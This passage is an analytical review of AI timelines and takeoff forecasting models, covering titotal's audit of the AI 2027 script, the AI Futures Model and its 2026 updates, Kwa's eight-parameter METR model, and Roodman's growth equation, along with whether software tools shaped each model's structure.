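As with Davidson's changes to Cotra's model, the individual effects do not add up to the totals, and each simulation has some random error. The most important change replaces a simple speed-up with Davidson's assumption that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. Adding uncertainty to the 10% reduction moved the medians by only a month, though titotal had called the reduction one of the most influential inputs. Both findings can be correct, because changing the reduction to 5% or 20% has a large effect on any one run, but a range that includes both higher and lower values barely moves the median.

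titotal thought the new treatment of superexponential growth made little sense. In the updated time horizon model, a quarter of runs start with superexponential growth, a tenth are subexponential, and most of the others become superexponential later, at a horizon the script picks at random. Lifland's reason is that the argument about skills is stronger for very long tasks, but he is not certain that a delayed start is the right way to represent this.

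Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly could. They kept their main conclusion, and after the update the two models still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland put the chance above 10% even without the superexponential growth that titotal disputed. The audit had little effect on whether 2027 looks possible, but a shift of more than a year is substantial for a reader who wants the most likely year. The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full coding automation later again, to roughly three to five years beyond the April estimate, mainly by changing how it modelled AI's help with AI research.

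These large shifts support one commenter's more general complaint that authors who choose a function and then parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. titotal made a similar point with six curves, each of which could be said to fit METR's data if one accepts some reason for ignoring certain points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. Lifland admits that he probably tuned the parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. But he says that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in significant part because of the model, which would be strange if it had only reflected what its authors already thought.

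### What helped the audit and what delayed it

Johnson and titotal could find these problems because the code was public, short and divided into functions. Johnson isolated step 2 without rewriting the rest. titotal could run step 3 in reverse, and could prove that the RE-Bench curve was not an input by searching the code for it. They could not have done any of this through a playground, which would have had no control for `calculate_base_time`.

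Access to the code was not enough to reveal the model's flaws. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider describes running the script and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because that assumption looked suspicious. They admit to missing how strange the curve was, along with several other issues titotal found. Changing the input removed the assumption from the results but did not show what was wrong with it, which titotal discovered by writing down the equation.

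Readers could also get different numbers from the same public code. A commenter removed AI assistance from what appears to be Lifland's second model, and its median moved from about the start of 2029 to March 2031. titotal reports a shift of four years for what seems to be the same change. They may have switched off different settings, since the model includes AI assistance in more than one place. titotal also noticed that the script seems to start each simulation from the current date on the computer's clock, so an unchanged copy could give a later answer if run a month later. Johnson shared his modified files in an online folder but warned that he had edited them as he went and had not meant them as a permanent record.

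Keeping the prose, graphs and code separately caused the largest delay. The write-up described a RE-Bench fit that the code did not use, the graph used a 15% reduction that appeared in neither model, and titotal had to reconstruct the equations before anyone could discuss them. If the team had generated its graphs from the script, the 15% curve could not have appeared by accident.

Some errors would have remained even then. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic corrected Lifland's reasoning about how long AI would take to become cheap and fast enough. He had combined speed and cost when he should have combined speed and the number of copies. The script correctly used the median he entered, 6.9 months, but the answer should have been 0.7 years (about 8 months) on one set of data and 1.9 years (about 23 months) on another.

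Lifland's working notes for a simulator of AI takeoff, *Pseudocode for the model*, suggest why descriptions become outdated. He does not say in the notes whether any AI 2027 forecast used the simulator, so its flaws are not evidence against the timelines script. The simulator follows ten research teams that choose from 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment takes time to design, program, run and analyse. A successful one makes algorithms more efficient, which speeds up all later work except running experiments. A team with better "research taste" picks the best experiment from a larger random sample.

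The notes describe these rules in detail and link to code. Lifland had already adjusted the constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable. But according to the task list at the end, he still had to write an introduction with "appropriate very strong caveats", an easy description of the method, and the conclusions. He also had to decide how to measure AI performance and how to check the combination of compute and algorithms against past data.

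## The AI Futures Model and METR's eight-parameter reply

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecasting models with the AI Futures Model, a single 33-parameter simulator of both timelines and takeoff. Six weeks later, METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, in which its researcher Thomas Kwa responded with an eight-parameter model. He based it on the larger model and asked nearly the same question, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the other 25 parameters contribute.

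### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model simulates software research at a leading AI company, whose computing power and human staff grow on schedules set outside the model. As in the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up the research that improves it. The same formulas apply throughout, but the AI Futures Project describes the results in three stages.

In Stage 1, AI automates coding, ending with an automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace the company's whole coding staff using 5% of its compute. Each forecaster estimates the time horizon an AC would need and how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows. Together these estimates give the effective compute an AC requires, which Cotra had to estimate from brains and evolution. Because horizons depend on effective compute and not directly on the date, a slowdown in chip purchases delays the AC, and help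 from AI brings it forward.

Automated coding lets the company set up experiments faster, but the company soon has too few computers to run them. Stage 2 therefore depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. With better taste, the company makes more research progress with the same computers. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the company's AI research without people.

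Stage 3 runs from SAR to superintelligence. The model also estimates when AI will reach an intermediate milestone called TED-AI, at which it is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In some simulations, this stage takes months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more computers to reach superintelligence.

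The difference depends largely on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Let b be the time that one doubling of research speed takes, as a fraction of the time the previous doubling took, if only taste improves. The AI Futures Project calculates its median value as

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 2.8 years when b is 0.7 and 7.4 years when it is 1.2. The new model is very unsure of this number. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7. Growth in computing power also shortens the doublings, so actual takeoffs in the model are faster than b alone implies.

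The estimate of how fast taste improves comes from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Davidson's external reviewer distrusted this kind of evidence. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model that much on timelines, and trusts it even less on takeoff.

The model's website shows the forecasts, controls for changing the inputs, and a diagram of the model's parts beside a full explanation of each. Separate documents explain the adjustments that the forecasters make by hand. Readers can also choose whether horizons grow exponentially, faster than exponentially or slower, so they can explore one disputed structural assumption without editing code. Later updates link to saved forecasts with labels for forecaster and date, which Davidson's website lacked, so readers can compare versions.

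### Five years of corrections

With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 time horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay, years |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 |
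| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 |

Most of these changes correct the model rather than respond to new events. The two years in the first row come partly from adding diminishing returns to research, which the original AI 2027 script left out, and partly from correcting the faulty formula that titotal exposed. The AI Futures Project says that formula explains only half of the excess speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder, and an overly optimistic interpolation method explains the other half.

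The new model still assumes that horizons reach infinity on a finite date, the assumption titotal disliked most, because its authors expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to exponential growth delays the AC by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the AC arrives in 2030. The model can therefore produce an early date without an infinite horizon, although Kokotajlo doubts that his other inputs should stay the same if the curve changes.

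He also explained the faster recent trend without superexponential growth. Companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can't keep increasing this spending at the same pace once it makes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate.

Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He added time for undiscovered mistakes and for data shortages, which the model doesn't represent separately. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 forecast and thinks events have vindicated it.

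### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's whole model is a formula for software progress and a formula for automation:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × S / E)

S is software efficiency, C is compute and L is the number of human researchers. Effective compute is C × S. AI can do a share f of research tasks, and f reaches 50% when effective compute reaches E. As in Davidson's model, researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) researchers. α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly further software improvements get harder.

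The note lists eight assumptions.

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated, f, in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to research, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers, L | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
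| Compute, C | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

Kwa uses triangular distributions for the five ranges, meaning the probability rises linearly from one end to a peak, then falls linearly to the other end. The ranges are educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. He wrote the model and the note in about 15 hours, and the code is in a single notebook.

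The range for 1/v is wider than it looks because 1/v is an exponent. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, or about 4.5 times as much at the low end and 67 times at the high end. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much at the low end and 240 million times at the high end.

The run below uses the midpoint of every range. It shows how the two formulas interact, but it isn't one of Kwa's published runs.

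| Start of year | Tasks automated | Researchers per remaining task, from automation | Yearly growth of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6 times | 5.0 times |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 2030 | 94% | 17 times | 3.3 times |
| 2032 | 98% | 55 times | 2.7 times |
| 2033 | 99% | about 100 times | 2.6 times |

Software progress slows even though automation puts a hundred times as many people on each remaining task. Because α is only about 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output by a factor of 2.7. Meanwhile, improvements keep getting harder, and growth in compute slows after 2029. This run has no runaway explosion, and automation reaches 99% mainly because compute and software continue to grow quickly.

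Kwa's median for 99% automation is late 2032, although the note gives mid-2032 elsewhere. In most of his simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, and software is 1,000 to 10,000,000 times as efficient, although the note's list of observations gives the upper efficiency figure as 100,000,000. Neither discrepancy matters much, because Kwa chose the inputs roughly.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis finds that only β and v change the predicted date much. The labour share has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly, so progress is fast whichever has more weight. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own numbers are less conclusive, because he says the date reaches 2036 when 1/v is above 3.6, which is inside his range. If the distribution peaks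 in the middle, about a tenth of his draws are that high.

### What the small model leaves out

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Part of general research work |
| Automation of coding | Can reach 100% | Approaches 100% without reaching it |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (ρ = −2) | None |
| Labour and compute | Slight complements (ρ = −0.15) | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) |
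| Role of time horizons | Set the AC's compute requirement | None |

Most of these simplifications make Kwa's forecast later. Under Davidson's production function, automating 90% of tasks with unlimited AI labour multiplies output by 32 when ρ is −2, but only by 10 with no substitution. Removing research taste has a larger effect after coding is automated, because taste drives the later acceleration in the AI Futures Model. Kwa therefore treats his model as a forecast of timelines only. It can't predict how long it will take to get from an SAR to superintelligence.

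Some of the gap between the two dates also comes from the ceiling on automation. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, so AI can do every coding task once the curve is 95% of the way to its ceiling. At that point, the same curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at 95%. In the midpoint run above, Kwa's model reaches 95% in the first half of 2030 but doesn't reach 99% until the start of 2033.

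The Cobb-Douglas formula, by contrast, multiplies powers of labour and compute, so unlimited compute gives unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland told Kwa that he found this implausible. Kwa replied that it seemed less strange to him, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period, too little to affect the results much. A developer of the AI Futures Model answered in the comments that this isn't true of that model, where full automation of coding makes labour far more abundant, but accepted the approximation in Kwa's model.

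Kwa's main objection to the large model is to one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this number well. He would rather measure uplift, the amount by which AI increases the productivity of the people using it. In his model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so the range for f in January 2026 corresponds to uplift of 1.33 to 2 times.

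The AI Futures author doubted that uplift would narrow the range much, because there was so little evidence about its level or trend. Kwa offered a rough test. If uplift was 1.6 times at the start of 2026, AI had automated 37.5% of tasks. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, automation was rising too steeply for an AC to be as far away as 2049. The author replied that 1.6 was an outdated number on the website and should have been 1.8. The correction steepens the curve, which helps Kwa's argument, but neither number was a measurement. After talking, they agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

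The same author thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040. Kwa conceded that he was less certain overall than his model implied, but he did not want to widen its ranges artificially. Another commenter objected that Kwa had treated removing a source of uncertainty as an improvement in itself, when the uncertainty might be real. The narrow range is a serious weakness of the smaller model. Its median is close to the larger model's, but Lifland's December forecast had a 90th percentile of 2085, and Kwa's simulations contain little that would produce such a late date.

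Kwa regards the similar medians as evidence that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because he changed the equations, the milestone and the data together, and some of the effects cancel. His compute schedule also approximates the larger model's after 2030. A cleaner comparison would remove one mechanism at a time and keep everything else the same. One commenter did roughly the reverse by adding bottlenecks to Kwa's model, which delayed the date by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered more.

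### April 2026: new data and new judgments

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Some of the reasons were new data. METR had published revised time horizon measurements with a faster trend, and the forecasters added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Others were judgments. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Data and judgment both lowered the estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, as they added the new measurements and reanalysed the old ones.

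Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed, but a rough estimate is possible. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months at four months per doubling, or less if doublings get shorter over time. At a constant rate, the shorter doubling time saves 15 months for every ten doublings that remain. The change in the required horizon therefore probably explains at most a third of Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half. Lifland's median moved at least as far, and the update lists no change to his required horizon.

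The forecasters also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the AC would arrive in 2028. By July, preliminary analysis had raised the estimate to 75%.

### Horizons too long to measure

The April update called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. In May, METR said measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kokotajlo's revised requirement of one working year is about 2,000 hours, so anyone using the trend to forecast when AI will meet it has to extrapolate seven doublings past that limit. He uses the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter than the more widely quoted horizon at 50%, so the limit may take a little longer to affect the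 figure he uses.

The limit also makes the dispute about superexponential growth harder to settle. If doublings now take four months, three more take 12 months at a constant rate and 10.8 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. Measurement error could easily hide that five-week difference. After seven doublings the difference is seven months, but by then the horizons are too long for METR's tasks. Longer tasks cost much more to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. In December, Kokotajlo had feared that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up, just when forecasters needed to know whether horizons were heading towards infinity.

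Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem, because the horizon also depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The horizons for these two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. That is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. A forecaster who says that an AC needs a one-year horizon therefore also has to specify the kind of task.

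In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that real research involves messier work and much shorter horizons. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Redwood Research, by contrast, finds that the gap between internal tasks and METR's doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparably detailed data.

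### August 2026: uplift and revenue

In August the forecasters reduced their dependence on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways of estimating the effective compute an AC needs, one based on coding uplift and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results. Uplift gets the most weight, so the forecasters largely adopted Kwa's proposal six months after he made it.

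This also changed the role of the model's automation curve. In the comments on Kwa's note, the AI Futures author had said that the curve only predicts how much coding automation speeds up progress before the AC and doesn't set the AC's requirement. In the new uplift version, forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the curve determines the requirement. AI Futures kept a ceiling above 100% because they think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks.

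The AI Futures Project also published a model with only three parameters, which it says gives similar results to the full uplift version. The model doubles uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows below each change one of these estimates.

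| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 times, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 times | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The definition of an AC matters less here than with time horizons, as the forecasters had hoped. The present level of uplift matters more, but the evidence on it conflicts. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 times in a survey, but Kokotajlo suspects they overestimate.

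The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight. The AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same simulator to predict how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in it would affect them all.

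Another August change made the simulator represent the training run in which a company applies its software improvements, so improvements no longer take effect as soon as someone invents them. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson's reviewer had asked for a similar delay in the Full Takeoff Model. The forecasters also now state explicitly that their dates assume no government or company deliberately slows AI development.

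### November 2026: a speed-up the model had nearly ruled out

On 5 November, METR estimated that research progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three.

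Kwa's model would have done no better. In the midpoint run, AI makes software research about 1.2 times as productive by November 2026. Setting every input to the end of its range that most favours a speed-up raises this to about 2 times, and the effect on total progress is smaller because compute grows on a fixed schedule. Kwa had written that he probably couldn't test the model against the past, since AI had automated so little research before 2025. METR's estimate is therefore one of the first real tests of either model. If it is right, both models' forecasts were too slow, even though the AI Futures Model has 25 more parameters than Kwa's.

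All the AI Futures forecasters now expect an SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to his post quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several simple extrapolations alongside the simulator to make these forecasts.

| Method | SAR arrives |
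|---|---|
| Simulator, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software research speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

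To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues kept the simulator's equations and inputs but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. This is a quick way to use new evidence without rebuilding a model. But the surviving runs come from a part of the distribution that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August, and discarding runs wouldn't fix a wrong equation. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. The forecasters looked for the cause of the model's error in its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions.

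Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind the change either. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Readers can still change the simulator's inputs, but they can't tell from the published report whether 1.7 is the right number to match.

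The estimate surprised some specialists more than others. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi changed his own views only slightly, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

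## Did the tool or the theory set the structure?

The six models differ both in their tools and in what they calculate. The last column of this table lists only checks that people outside each team have published, so there may be other, unpublished checks.

| Model | Tool | Does AI speed up AI research? | Investment | Uncertainty | Inputs | Outsiders' checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Notebook and spreadsheets | No | Fixed schedule | Random draws for the requirement, three versions of the trends | Not stated | Changed inputs |
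| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Python simulator with inputs in a Google Sheet | Yes | Rules that respond to automation | Random draws | 66 | Changed inputs, checked formulas, changed structure |
| *GATE* (2025) | Optimizer | Only by making the world richer | A planner chooses it | Presets | Over 40 | Changed inputs, read the printed equations |
| AI 2027 timelines (2025) | Python script | Yes | Fixed schedule | Random draws | Not stated | Reran it, changed inputs, checked formulas, changed structure |
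| AI Futures Model (2025) | Simulator with a website | Yes | Fixed schedule | Random draws, then adjustments by hand | 33 | Built a simpler version |
| METR's model (2026) | Notebook | Yes | Fixed schedule | Random draws | 8 | Changed structure |

Cotra's model is the only one of the six that projects its trends in a spreadsheet, and the only one in which AI doesn't speed up AI research. *GATE* is the only one built around an optimizer, and the only one in which investment depends on future returns. The tools may have shaped these models, but there are other possible explanations. Cotra's model is also the oldest, which could explain why it leaves out that speedup, and anyone who had already decided to model a far-sighted planner would have needed an optimizer.

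### The causal claim, premise by premise

The claim that a tool set a model's structure has three premises:

1. The tool made some features cheap to build or run, and others expensive.
2. The authors included cheap features, or left out expensive ones, because of the cost.
3. With a different tool, the authors would have built a different model.

Direct evidence shows that the models took different amounts of computation and labor. Epoch AI gives computation as at least part of the reason for six of *GATE*'s simplifications, and it asked for outside help with running Davidson's model thousands of times. Kwa, by contrast, built his eight-parameter model and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

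The only direct evidence that coding effort or computing time influenced authors' choices concerns mechanisms they left out. The clearest example is *GATE*'s planner, which never revises a mistaken plan. Computing time is the only reason Epoch AI gives for this. No author reports adding a mechanism because it took only a few lines of code, but that is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since authors usually explain omissions as limitations and defend additions as realistic. The evidence that authors added mechanisms because they were easy to code is therefore only correlational. Davidson's simulator has many more mechanisms than Cotra's spreadsheets, and at least one of the simulator's mechanisms was switched off in the draft and on in the published version.

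The premise about a different tool is the hardest to test. The best test would be for the same person to build the same theory in two tools. The February 2025 update of Davidson's model comes closest, because its author moved from the playground to spreadsheets and lost the feedback loops. But the author also thought the loops mattered little, so convenience was only part of the reason. Lifland, by contrast, kept the AI 2027 script in Python but replaced its treatment of research effort within about a month. Python could run both versions, so it can't explain why he chose either.

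Theory can also determine the tool. Davidson used a simulation because he knew of no simple way to solve his feedback loops by hand. If he worked out the loops before choosing the software, simulators and feedback would appear together in the table even though simulators had not influenced the theory.

### Rival explanations

The question an author wanted to answer explains much of the model's structure. Cotra asked when developers could afford a training run of a given size, and fixed schedules for prices and budgets are enough to answer that. Davidson asked how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Feedback has its largest effect in that period, so he could hardly leave it out. This explanation works less well for the AI 2027 script and Kwa's model, which include feedback even though they forecast dates.

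Davidson's earlier work is another plausible explanation. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed the chance that world output would grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. He explained the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years with endogenous growth theory, in which output pays for the people, capital and technology that raise output further. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he says he spent much of his early work on the report analysing a model by his colleague David Roodman, in which a larger economy grows faster. Davidson had therefore worked closely with feedback loops at least two years before he published his simulator.

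Growth economics also had two established ways to treat investment. In the Solow-Swan model, a standard growth model from the 1950s, society reinvests a fixed share of its output. In other models, people plan ahead and choose how much to invest. Davidson's rules are closer to Solow-Swan, while *GATE* has a planner. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also uses fixed shares, but he warns that they are more of a problem in an exploding economy than in one that is settling down, because people would adjust to such large changes and might even foresee them. This is a theoretical reason to build a planner, regardless of which software is convenient.

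Later authors also borrowed from earlier ones. Davidson and *GATE* based their training requirements on Cotra's, Lifland took his new treatment of research effort from Davidson, and Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model. Every model in the table after Davidson's has some kind of feedback, whether its authors used a notebook, a script or an optimizer. Publication year therefore predicts feedback about as well as the tool does.

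Borrowing can't explain why Cotra left feedback out, though, because the idea was available to her. Roodman, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft of her report two months before he published his own model, which depends entirely on feedback. The most likely explanation is still the question she was asking, along with her view that the training requirement was much more uncertain than everything else.

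### One language, several structures

Cotra's notebook, Davidson's simulator and the AI 2027 script are all written in Python, but they have little structure in common. The notebook combines several estimates of one quantity, the simulator moves an economy forward step by step, and the script adds up how long AI will take to pass a series of milestones. If the language had determined their structure, the three models would probably be more alike.

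All three use random draws, as does Kwa's notebook. *GATE*, which has to search for the best plan in every run, offers presets instead. Cotra's own model does both, with random draws in its notebook and presets in its spreadsheets. The pattern suggests that tools affect how authors handle uncertainty more than which causes they include.

A plausible reason is that adding random draws to a Python program requires ranges for the inputs but no new theory, so programming effort and running time can easily determine whether an author includes them. To add a feedback loop, an author has to believe that it exists and estimate how strong it is, which takes much more work than writing the few lines of code.

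### Roodman's equation

Roodman estimated his model's parameters from historical data, whereas most parameters in the six AI models were chosen by judgment. His model describes gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and has no variable for AI. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a less technical account.

Without randomness, the equation is

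dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B) + δ × y

where y is GWP, s is the rate at which the world reinvests output, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. Dividing by y shows that the economy's growth rate is s × y^B + δ. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and once reinvestment outweighs decay, GWP reaches infinity on a finite date.

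This is the same type of curve that titotal found in the AI 2027 script. If δ is zero and B is about 0.15, Roodman's equation makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last, as the script does. A forecaster with a short Python script and an economist with a statistical estimator therefore arrived at the same formula, although they applied it to different things.

The formula is also much older than either program. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of world population data and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman can't tell how they did the fit "in the age of the slide rule". The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

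History is less smooth than this, so Roodman adds random shocks:

dY = (s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1 + B)) dW

dW is a tiny random step up or down, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Because growth depends on the current size of the economy, a shock has lasting effects. An epidemic that shrinks output also slows the growth that follows, and in some simulated histories the economy takes off thousands of years earlier than in others.

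Roodman says he chose a model with one variable and this form of random term because they made the mathematics tractable. Replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that William Feller studied in 1951 and that economists use in finance. Its known solution gives the probability of each possible GWP at a later date. With most other random terms, Roodman would have had to simulate many histories for every set of parameters he tried. But B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, and he warns that this could make the model misjudge how random economic history has been.

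This is direct evidence that convenience shaped a model's structure, which is rare among the six AI models. But the constraint came from the small number of equations with known solutions, so a different programming language would not have removed it. Roodman also had a theoretical reason for using one variable. He shows that when population, capital and technology all accelerate together, each eventually behaves as if it followed a one-variable equation. He left a version with several variables and random shocks for later because it was technically daunting.

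### Fitting the equation to 12,000 years

Roodman (2020) uses maximum likelihood. His program calculates the probability of each GWP figure given the one before it, then adjusts four parameters until the whole recorded series is as probable as possible. This would be very awkward in a spreadsheet, since a single probability can require adding up millions of terms. A July 2020 draft of the paper links to two public repositories, one for the data and code and one for asdf, the package that does the fitting.

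His preferred series has 36 observations. It runs from 10,000 BCE, when he puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If δ is negligible, a doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 47%, so the next doubling takes 32% less time.

Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that GWP never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because natural resources or some other limit missing from the model would matter long before then. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent history suggests, and could either grow enormously or collapse.

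### What estimation allows

The standard error on B measures uncertainty using the data. The corresponding number in the AI 2027 script, the 10% reduction per doubling, was a judgment, and so was the range Lifland later gave it. Roodman could also test his equation against a version with a constant underlying growth rate, and data from the past million years clearly rejected the constant rate.

He also tested the maximum likelihood estimator by generating artificial histories from known parameters and checking whether it could recover them. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for nonlinear least squares, the method the economist Michael Kremer had used on population data in 1993. The test favours maximum likelihood, though, because the artificial histories came from the equation that method assumes.

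Roodman tested the model by simulating GWP at each date using only earlier data. When he fitted it to history up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier growth. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Davidson's external reviewer had wanted a similar test of the Full Takeoff Model.

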